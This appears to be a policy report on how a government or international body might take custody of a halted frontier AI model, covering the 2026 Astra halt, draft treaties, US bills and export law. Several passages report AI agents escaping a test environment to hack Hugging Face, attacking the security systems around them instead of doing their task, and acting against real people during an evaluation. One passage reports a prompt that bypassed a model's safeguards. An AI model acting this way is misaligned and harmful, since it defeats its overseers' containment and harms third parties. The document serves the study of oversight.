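# Transferring Custody of a Halted Frontier AI Model to a Government or International Research Body

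## What it means to take custody of a halted AI model

A government or an international research body takes custody of a halted AI model when it acquires lawful possession and control of a model whose training has stopped because of something the model did or proved able to do. The developer may agree to the transfer or resist it, may keep a copy or lose every copy, and may or may not remain the legal owner. The aim is to study the model under controlled conditions and find out whether training can safely resume.

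No government appears to have completed such a transfer. There are draft treaties and bills, several US interventions against particular models in 2026, laws written for other kinds of property, and older arrangements for holding dangerous materials. The subject became less hypothetical in August 2026, when OpenAI stopped part of its training while it examined a model that might have crossed one of its danger thresholds.

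### Weights, checkpoints and what a halt leaves behind

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of those connections whenever the network makes mistakes. Engineers call these strengths weights (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Training produces a very large file of these numbers, which "capture what the model has learned", according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the public release of models. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further. Copying the file costs next to nothing, even though developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

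A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers save them regularly so that a crash does not force them to start over. Most companies keep their checkpoints secret, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US research institute, publishes them all for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 days passed from the start of training to the evaluation of the main model, on a cluster of 1,024 chips, with pauses for crashes and restarts. Ai2 released the model, then resumed the same run. According to VentureBeat's *Ai2's new Olmo 3.1 extends reinforcement learning training*, another 21 days on 224 chips produced the stronger Olmo 3.1. The model saved when the run first stopped was therefore complete enough to publish and could still be trained into a better one.

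When a training run stops for safety reasons, the halted model is the one that met the trigger, including its saved checkpoints. A trigger is a test result or event that requires training to stop under a rule agreed in advance. OpenAI's August halt is the clearest real case. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that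 point.

The halt was partial, and Astra was only one of its causes. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After both events, the company suspended reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

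Astra itself still worked, and OpenAI's evaluators kept testing it. It got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, and on a newer set of problems it used two previously undiscovered flaws. OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient and restarted the large run on August 28. *Path to Astra* (2026), the OpenAI paper that reports the test results, confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records the model's release on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

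### From coordinated pausing to the July 2026 letter

Triggered halts were proposed before any model had set one off. In 2023, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a five-step scheme. First, frontier models are tested for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. Other developers are told of the failure and pause work on similar models. Investigators then analyse the model and put precautions in place, and work resumes only once the model meets a safety threshold. Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme stops no work until a model fails a test.

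Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure, through a contract between developers and a shared auditor, to a legal requirement with a regulator in charge. In all of them, the model stays with the developer, who isolates it, perhaps by cutting it off from outside networks, and does most of the work on it while a third party oversees the investigation. They acknowledged that a model might already be so dangerous that pausing its training would not be enough, but did not discuss who should hold it in that case.

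Three years later, on June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An open letter from AI company staff, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on July 28. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among those who signed. The blogger thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the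 option to slow down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose critique thezvi quotes, thought the wording far too mild and doubted that security measures could contain a system able to improve itself. If he is right about security, sealing or moving such a model would achieve little, and custody makes sense only for models that can't yet improve themselves. IFP, a US think tank, objected that "pacing" is vague. It proposed defining the word by setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and, once a company exceeds one, steering its staff and computing power towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI more widely. The letter left open what should happen to a model that crosses such a threshold.

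### Four things to do with the model

Deleting the model is the simplest option. It removes the hazard if every copy is deleted, but it also destroys the evidence needed to establish why the trigger fired or whether it was a false alarm. The developer would still have the code, data and staff to train a similar model.

The developer could instead keep the model under seal, with the files on its own machines but nobody allowed to run them except on agreed terms. Alaga and Schuett had something close to this in mind. OpenAI's handling of Astra was much looser, because the company decided for itself which work could continue. It moved safety and alignment research into its newly secured systems first.

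In a deposited-copy arrangement, a public body, the custodian, holds a copy of the model while the developer keeps its own. Public researchers can then run their own tests without waiting for the company, but there is a second site to guard. Under exclusive custody, only the custodian can use the model, and all other copies are deleted or locked.

Some of these choices are easier to reverse than others. A sealed model can later go to a custodian, and a deposited copy can later become the only one if the other copies can be found and deleted. Deletion rules out every other option, which is a reason to hesitate over it while the cause of the halt is still unknown.

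### Possession, control, ownership and permission to study

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that "nationalization," the usual term in discussions of governments and AI models, obscures more precise questions about custody, access and who makes the final decision. It also argues that seizing a company outright is only the most extreme of many options. For a single model, four things need to be distinguished.

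A government can control a model without possessing it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. The government did this by letter and did not need the weights. Anthropic still possessed the files but no longer had full control, because it could not sell the use of them.

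A developer can also still own a model after losing control of it. Ai2 developed Olmo and set the terms of its licence, but it cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Finally, an organisation can have permission to study a model without owning or controlling it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, runs companies' models with some of their safety filters switched off, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes. The companies agree to this, but they still own the models and decide who else may use them.

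### The powers a transfer may need

A public body that wants to act on a halted model may need the legal and practical power to stop the model's use, obtain a copy, exclude the developer, or carry out research. Different courses of action require different combinations of these powers.

| Course of action | Stop use | Obtain a copy | Exclude the developer | Carry out research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
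| Deletion | Yes | No | Yes, since every copy must go | No |
| Seal at the developer | Yes | No | In part: the developer holds files it may not freely run | Only on the developer's systems |
| Deposited copy | Only if the halt also binds the developer's copy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exclusive custody | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The power to stop use is the one a government has most plainly exercised, in the June directive. Anthropic thought that order unjustified, but said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. Research with the developer's consent is also familiar. OpenAI announced on August 7 that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, and a White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered the news of its delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*,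 2026).

Excluding the developer is much harder, because a model is a file. An inspector who takes away a flask of a dangerous substance also deprives the laboratory of it, but an inspector who copies a set of weights leaves the developer with exactly what it had before. To exclude the developer, the custodian must also find every other copy. Suppose a developer saved 40 checkpoints and stored each at three sites, making 120 files. A custodian that secures 119 of them does not have exclusive custody, and it may have no way of knowing that the last one exists.

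An early checkpoint may matter as much as the final one. Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* says that users can start further training from the finished model or from many intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders do build on published checkpoints. AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, for example, reports better instruction following and safety after that separate group trained Ai2's finished 7B model for roughly one more pass through the data. That reuse was welcome, but anyone holding a residual copy of a halted model (any copy left outside the custodian's control) could resume training from the point where it was halted.

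### The case for public custody and the case against

The main argument for custody is that the developer has a stake in the findings. OpenAI set the threshold that Astra met, ran the tests, judged the safeguards and decided when to resume. Its published evidence is favourable. In one test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model targeted the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task 56% of the time, while Astra never did. The figures may be sound, but OpenAI published them two days before launching the product they concern. Alaga and Schuett warned that developers can, intentionally or not, run evaluations in ways that keep their models below a danger threshold, and they expected outside testers to be less biased.

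Rivals have their own reason to want an outsider involved, because a company that pauses alone loses ground and each needs to know that the others have stopped too. A halted developer might secretly continue, and Alaga and Schuett also worried that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors. Forlini reports that when Pachocki announced OpenAI's halt, he told reporters that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate this kind of pacing.

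This argument is stronger for depositing a copy than for exclusive custody. To repeat a disputed test, a public laboratory needs a working copy or supervised access to one, and it does not matter whether the developer has another. Exclusive custody addresses a narrower concern, that the developer will secretly keep using or training the model, and it does so only if the search finds every other copy.

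The first argument against custody is the loss of expertise. The people who built a model understand it best, which is why Alaga and Schuett left most of the investigation to them. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind. Taking custody of one model is a far smaller step than taking over a company, but a custodian that shut out the developer's staff would have the same problem to a lesser degree.

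Thieves could target a second holder of the model as well as the first. Alaga and Schuett thought auditors were unlikely to match a leading developer's defences, and a public body would have to show that it could do better. Public status doesn't guarantee careful handling either. In July 2026, during a routine evaluation by AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had no monitoring built to watch the tests as they ran. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm. OpenAI lost control of its own agents in the same month, so the two incidents don't show which kind of laboratory is safer, but a model can't be presumed safer simply because a public laboratory is running it.

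The remaining objection is that the state may want the model for its own use. The Cairo Review cites reports that the US National Security Agency used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and a model halted for its skill at hacking would be attractive for that work. The obvious safeguard is a purpose limit, a binding rule that the custodian may use the model only for stated kinds of research, but it works only if someone outside the custodian can enforce it.

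## What existing proposals would hand over, and to whom

None of the proposals below would give a public body exclusive custody of a halted model. A draft treaty and a US Senate bill, both from 2025, would entitle a public body to a copy of a model's weights, while the developer kept its own. Three US texts from 2026 would let the government stop a dangerous model but leave the files with the developer. Other plans call for a public or international laboratory to train advanced models. Those models would not need to be transferred later, but the plans don't settle what happens to the models companies already have.

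### A treaty right to checkpoints

Researchers at MIRI wrote the most detailed of these proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the US and China. Members would commit to preventing artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

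The draft regulates training runs according to how much computation they use, measured in floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A run of fewer than 10²² operations needs no permission, and a run of more than 10²⁴ is illegal. Between those limits, the government of the country concerned must report the planned run in advance to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the code and data. Inspectors from both the US and China must then approve the run in writing, at the site, before it can start.

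The Technical Body can request copies of checkpoints from these monitored runs, including the final trained model, and the state must provide them. The Technical Body needs no particular reason for the request. Under a separate clause, it can order a pause in one run, or in a whole class of runs, if monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the pause lasts until the Technical Body considers it safe to continue. A halt therefore doesn't automatically trigger a transfer, but the Technical Body could pause a run and request the model on the same day.

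The state would have to deliver the files but usually won't have them, so it would need either the developer's cooperation or a domestic law that compels delivery. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from the training site, so the state would have to send the checkpoints by some other route. Scher and colleagues leave the details to a future annex.

The developer doesn't have to delete anything, so it would be depositing a copy. Officials of the Technical Body would test the copy at the body's own facilities or in a monitored data centre. Governments would need the owner's permission to use a model trained elsewhere, which implies that the transfer doesn't change who owns it. The tests are mainly meant to establish whether the treaty's limits on computing and research need to change, although the commentary also mentions tests for dangerous capabilities and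 unexpected behaviour. Those would answer much of what investigators want to know about a halted model. It is less clear that the Technical Body could spend a year studying a model's internals to learn why it misbehaved.

Another provision could undermine the arrangement by requiring the Technical Body to give the US and China, unfiltered, all information it receives or generates that bears on compliance. If that information includes model weights, each country would get the other's models, which contradicts the rule that governments gain no access to models they did not train. The rule against access is more specific and would presumably prevail, but negotiators would have to settle this before either country handed over a checkpoint.

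The veto is a bigger problem. An Executive Council, initially just the US and China, oversees the Technical Body, and either member can veto its decisions. On a plain reading, the veto covers pause orders and requests for checkpoints, so either government could shield its own country's developers. The other government has more leverage before a training run, when its inspectors can refuse to let it begin.

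### Models beyond the treaty's reach

The right to checkpoints covers only models that are small by current standards. The two US bills that define a frontier system set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's ceiling. A halted model of that size would either be illegal under the treaty or predate it.

If a government discovers an illegal run, it has to report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the Technical Body's approval. The draft has no rule on who holds the weights in the meantime. The Technical Body can also grant exceptions, subject to the same vetoes, for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work that its director-general considers safe. An exception can allow a run above the ceiling if the Technical Body oversees it. Someone who wanted to train a halted model further to study it would probably need such an exception.

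Developers would keep models trained before the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations in mid-2025. Developers had openly released the weights of many of them, and the researchers thought it infeasible to stop people from using those. They instead propose limiting further training to 10²³ operations per run. A developer whose model halted the day before the treaty took effect could keep the files and continue running the model, but could not resume large-scale training.

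This is deliberate. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to act before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once a system exists that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures than the draft contains. Astra may already be such a system, since its Critical rating was based on what it could do without further training.

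The only property the draft lists for surrender is hardware. The Executive Council can require a state that breaks the rules to give up AI chips. A state that leaves the treaty must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and other assets that could enable superintelligence during a 12-month notice period. The draft's only example of these other assets is chip-making equipment, so it is unclear whether model weights would count.

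Controlling chips would at least limit what anyone could do with a residual copy. Nobody could lawfully assemble more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of that size would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. This limit would be a serious obstacle to retraining a stolen model, but a much smaller one to running it.

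The proposal acknowledges that no government is ready to sign such a treaty and outlines a hypothetical six-stage path towards one. In the second stage, the US and China would exchange confidential annual disclosures describing the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems, but not their weights or algorithms. The right to checkpoints would come only with the treaty, in the fourth stage.

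### Weights for the Energy Department

A national legislature could create a similar right without a treaty. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join an evaluation programme at the US Department of Energy. On request, they would have to give the Secretary of Energy any materials the programme needed, which could include the model's weights, source code, training data and design details. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

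The Secretary could request a model without any triggering event, even if it had passed every test. The bill is less clear about unfinished models. Anyone who takes steps to start a training run of the relevant size counts as a developer, but an advanced system is defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a safety alarm stopped a run at half that amount, the developer could argue that no advanced system existed yet and that it had no weights to deliver.

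The bill would give the Energy Department a copy of the model but very little power over it. Once a developer had joined the programme and supplied what the Secretary requested, it could deploy its system even if the system did badly in the tests. The Department could not use its findings to halt training or block a release. It would report the risks to the developer and advise Congress.

The programme's broad research remit covers classified testing, simulated attacks by expert teams, blind evaluations by outside assessors, containment planning, and the study of whether a system might escape human control. The Secretary may request only materials necessary for the programme, which is a loose purpose limit at best. There are no rules on how the Department should store the weights or when it should delete them, even though the programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed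 it.

S. 2938 would also have the programme develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill would not give the Secretary authority to take over a company or a model, and Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could nationalize either.

### Blocking a model without taking it

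The main House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes nearly the opposite approach. Introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, it would give the government strong power to stop a model but no right to a copy. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

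The bill defines that phrase in some detail. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
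- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

For an emergency order, the risk must also be present or impending. If a developer has already stopped training and isolated the model, the Secretary may struggle to show that its development or use poses such a risk, so the power is better suited to a company that refuses to stop.

An order would first be provisional and last up to 45 days. The developer could apply for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, each time making a new finding based on the current facts. Astra's 27 days from first warning to release would fit inside a single provisional order.

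The developer would keep the files throughout. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", but an emergency order can cover only development, deployment and internal use, not storage. The Secretary could require better security as a condition of using a model, but could not order the company to deliver or delete the weights. The effect is close to a seal at the developer, enforced by penalties rather than physical controls. These penalties run up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations.

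An order under the FRONTIER Act automatically extends to modified versions of the model, such as fine-tuned or compressed ones, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It would not bind someone who had stolen a checkpoint and was working alone.

Private organisations would do most of the research. The largest developers would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department and give it timely access to the records, staff and systems it needed for its assessments. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Commerce officials could request its report and supporting materials, but the bill does not expressly entitle them to a working copy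 of the model.

The bill might even make custody harder to arrange. Section 8 would become the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a developer's work on a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Exclusive custody would limit that work, so a forced transfer of the only copy on this ground would be unenforceable unless Congress added a transfer power to section 8 or passed another law that expressly referred to it. A demand for a deposited copy might still be enforceable, because the developer could keep working with its own. Existing powers that rest on other grounds would remain. States could not fill the gap, because the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers to provide weights for catastrophic-risk assessments.

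It is also doubtful whether the responsible office could look after a dangerous model, which would require secure computers and specialist staff from the first day. The bill assigns most of its duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the position, with no funding and no special authority to hire experts. An earlier draft had given most of these duties to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing AI testing body, with $100 million a year for three years. The post predicts that the new office will be unprepared and underpowered.

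The main change lawmakers have sought since July concerns containment. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted new containment provisions and a September committee session to amend the bill. Containment rules would govern how a developer keeps a model from escaping and would not necessarily require moving the model. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

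### Who has to persuade whom

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own version at the same time, according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or agreed on how much power the government should have. As reported, the draft concerns release, so it might not cover a model that a company had halted in training and was using only internally. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, which would require some kind of access, but the report does not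 mention any transfer of weights.

A draft bill from Anthropic would set a much higher bar for stopping a model. In October, Politico published the draft, which the company had been circulating to lawmakers, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Department or to independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes the threshold as an imminent catastrophic risk.

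The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase but lets the Secretary act first, and a court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Anthropic's draft requires the government to win in court before it can stop anything. Hashim quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objected that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving a model unblocked. According to Hashim, Anthropic wanted protection from a capricious executive branch that had targeted it. The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes that concern easy to understand, because no court had examined the government's reasons beforehand.

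Delay would matter less for a halted model than for a product already on sale. If the developer had really stopped using the model's files, a judge could take the time to hear both sides. Nothing in the published accounts of Anthropic's draft suggests that a court could go further and order the developer to hand the model over. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

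### Public laboratories that train their own models

Some plans would have public institutions train advanced models from the start. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a highly secure laboratory supported by its member states. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. MAGIC would have custody of its own models from the first saved checkpoint. But a ban on further development would not by itself oblige a company to hand over the files of a model it had halted before MAGIC opened.

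Haydn Belfield's 2025 plan has four parts: stronger national regulation, an international agency to monitor it, an agreement to keep advanced chips from countries without certified regulation, and a partnership between the US, its allies and private companies. The partnership could carry out frontier training runs. Companies would take part as partners, so they would presumably negotiate the terms for contributing any existing models.

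In the same year, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty with no central laboratory. Developers using more than a set amount of computation would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. An international network of national AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would establish when development could be halted and who could halt it, but it would not transfer custody of the halted model.

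In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a centralised American project to acquire human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, with long-term government contracts for leading companies. Such contracts could bring private models under government control with their owners' consent. But the commission's aim was to win a race, and an organisation under pressure to build quickly is poorly suited to take custody of a model whose training has just stopped on safety grounds.

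Scher and colleagues reject joint development projects for now, because nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to make very advanced AI reliably follow human values. They would consider a globally monitored project only as one of the conditions for eventually lifting the treaty's restrictions. Their objection is to building new systems, so it applies less strongly to a laboratory that only examines an existing model. None of these plans describes such a laboratory.

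### The powers each proposal supplies

| Proposal | Stop use | Obtain a copy | Exclude the developer | Carry out research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training only, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | Yes, from runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | No | Yes, at the Technical Body's facilities |
| S. 2938 | No, except to enforce participation | Yes, on request | No | Yes, at the Energy Department |
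| FRONTIER Act | Yes, by renewable order | No | In part: the developer keeps files it may not freely use | Through licensed private organisations |
| Senate draft reported by Stan | Release only | None reported | None reported | Still under negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft, as described by Hashim | Yes, if a court agrees | None reported | None reported | Through outside evaluators who need no licence |
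| Conditional AI safety treaty | Yes, by pausing development | Audit access | No | Through audits |
| MAGIC | Yes, by a moratorium on other developers | Of its own models | Not from models that companies already hold | On its own models |
| Belfield's partnership or a centralised US project | Through separate regulation, if at all | Of its own models, and others by agreement | Only by agreement | On the models it holds |

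## Legal authority to take a model in the United States

No existing US statute clearly allows the federal government to take exclusive custody of a halted model. Several would help it stop some uses, and one or two might get it a copy, but Congress wrote them for other purposes, such as regulating steel, patents and bomb designs. Licensing a model is a smaller step than taking it from its developer. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* found that existing powers could support some tracking and licensing of frontier models, with the Defense Production Act and the export rules among the most promising, but that a robust system would still almost certainly need new legislation.

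The table gives the most generous plausible reading of each law. Many of these readings would face a serious challenge in court.

| Law | Stop use | Obtain a copy | Exclude the developer | Carry out research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | By foreign nationals | At most as a condition of a licence | Only its foreign staff | No |
| Defense Production Act | By diverting computing power | Through a compulsory order | No | Yes, on the copy supplied |
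| Emergency economic powers | If a foreigner has an interest in the model | No | By freezing the files in place | No |
| Invention Secrecy Act | No, only disclosure | Of a patent application | No | On the invention described |
| Atomic Energy Act | If the model contains nuclear secrets | No | By injunction | No |
| Forfeiture | Yes, after an offence | Yes | From the seized files | Yes, once the government owns them |
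| Injunction or receivership | Yes | A receiver could hold one | Temporarily | With the court's permission |

### Eighteen days in June

The government has used one of these laws, export control, to shut off particular AI models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

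At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Its central demand, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that, until further notice, the company obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

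The administration and Anthropic disagree about what led to the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and acted only after the company refused. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. Every other model it tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit Fable 5 had demonstrated. The company also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence.

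Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the order entirely, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

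No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

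### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that BIS has sent them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but that this one was unprecedented in its breadth.

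The letter relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations applies to items at unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second provision (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

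Both provisions concern exports and similar transfers. The order was therefore lawful only if a foreigner who queries a model on an American server and gets an answer has received an export. Rozenshtein separates three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model.

Export rules are easiest to apply to the weights. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign employee who works directly with the weights probably receives such a release, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review. Ordinary users don't, because the weights never leave the company's servers.

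Outputs are harder to classify. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not any outputs or controlled items. The essay in Harvard Law Review adds that a ban on access would control answers nobody has yet received, and that BIS itself has treated merely potential access to technology as less than a release.

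Commerce's legal position was weakest on access. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

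Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough questions can extract much of what a model knows, access looks like a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct human-readable source code from object code, the version a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. It is hard to see why laborious copying should matter for AI models but not for other software.

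Four House members, including Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications do. His explanation answers only part of the members' question, which was about the separate process for emerging technologies.

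### An export order against a halted model

The critics seem to have the better argument on remote access, but remote access matters less for a halted model, which may have no outside users. Only the developer's own staff would have access, and some of them would handle the weights directly. An order confined to the weights of an unreleased model would therefore be easier to defend than the June order, but it would also restrict less. The developer knows its employees' nationalities, so it would not need a complete shutdown like the one in June. Foreign employees would have to stop work until they had licences, while American employees could lawfully go on training the model. Rozenshtein points out that such a rule might exclude some of the researchers best able to fix whatever had alarmed the government.

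The strongest argument for custody under export law would rely on BIS's power to attach conditions to licences. BIS might let foreign staff return only if the developer deposited a copy of the model with CAISI, but a developer that could manage without those employees could refuse. The regulations define "transfer (in-country)", a phrase used in Lutnick's letter, as a change of user or use within a foreign country, so they would not stop one American company from giving its checkpoints to another.

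Export law could obstruct custody by an international body. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had placed export controls on a halted model's weights, sending them to a laboratory abroad would require a licence, and so would letting the laboratory's foreign scientists work on them in the United States.

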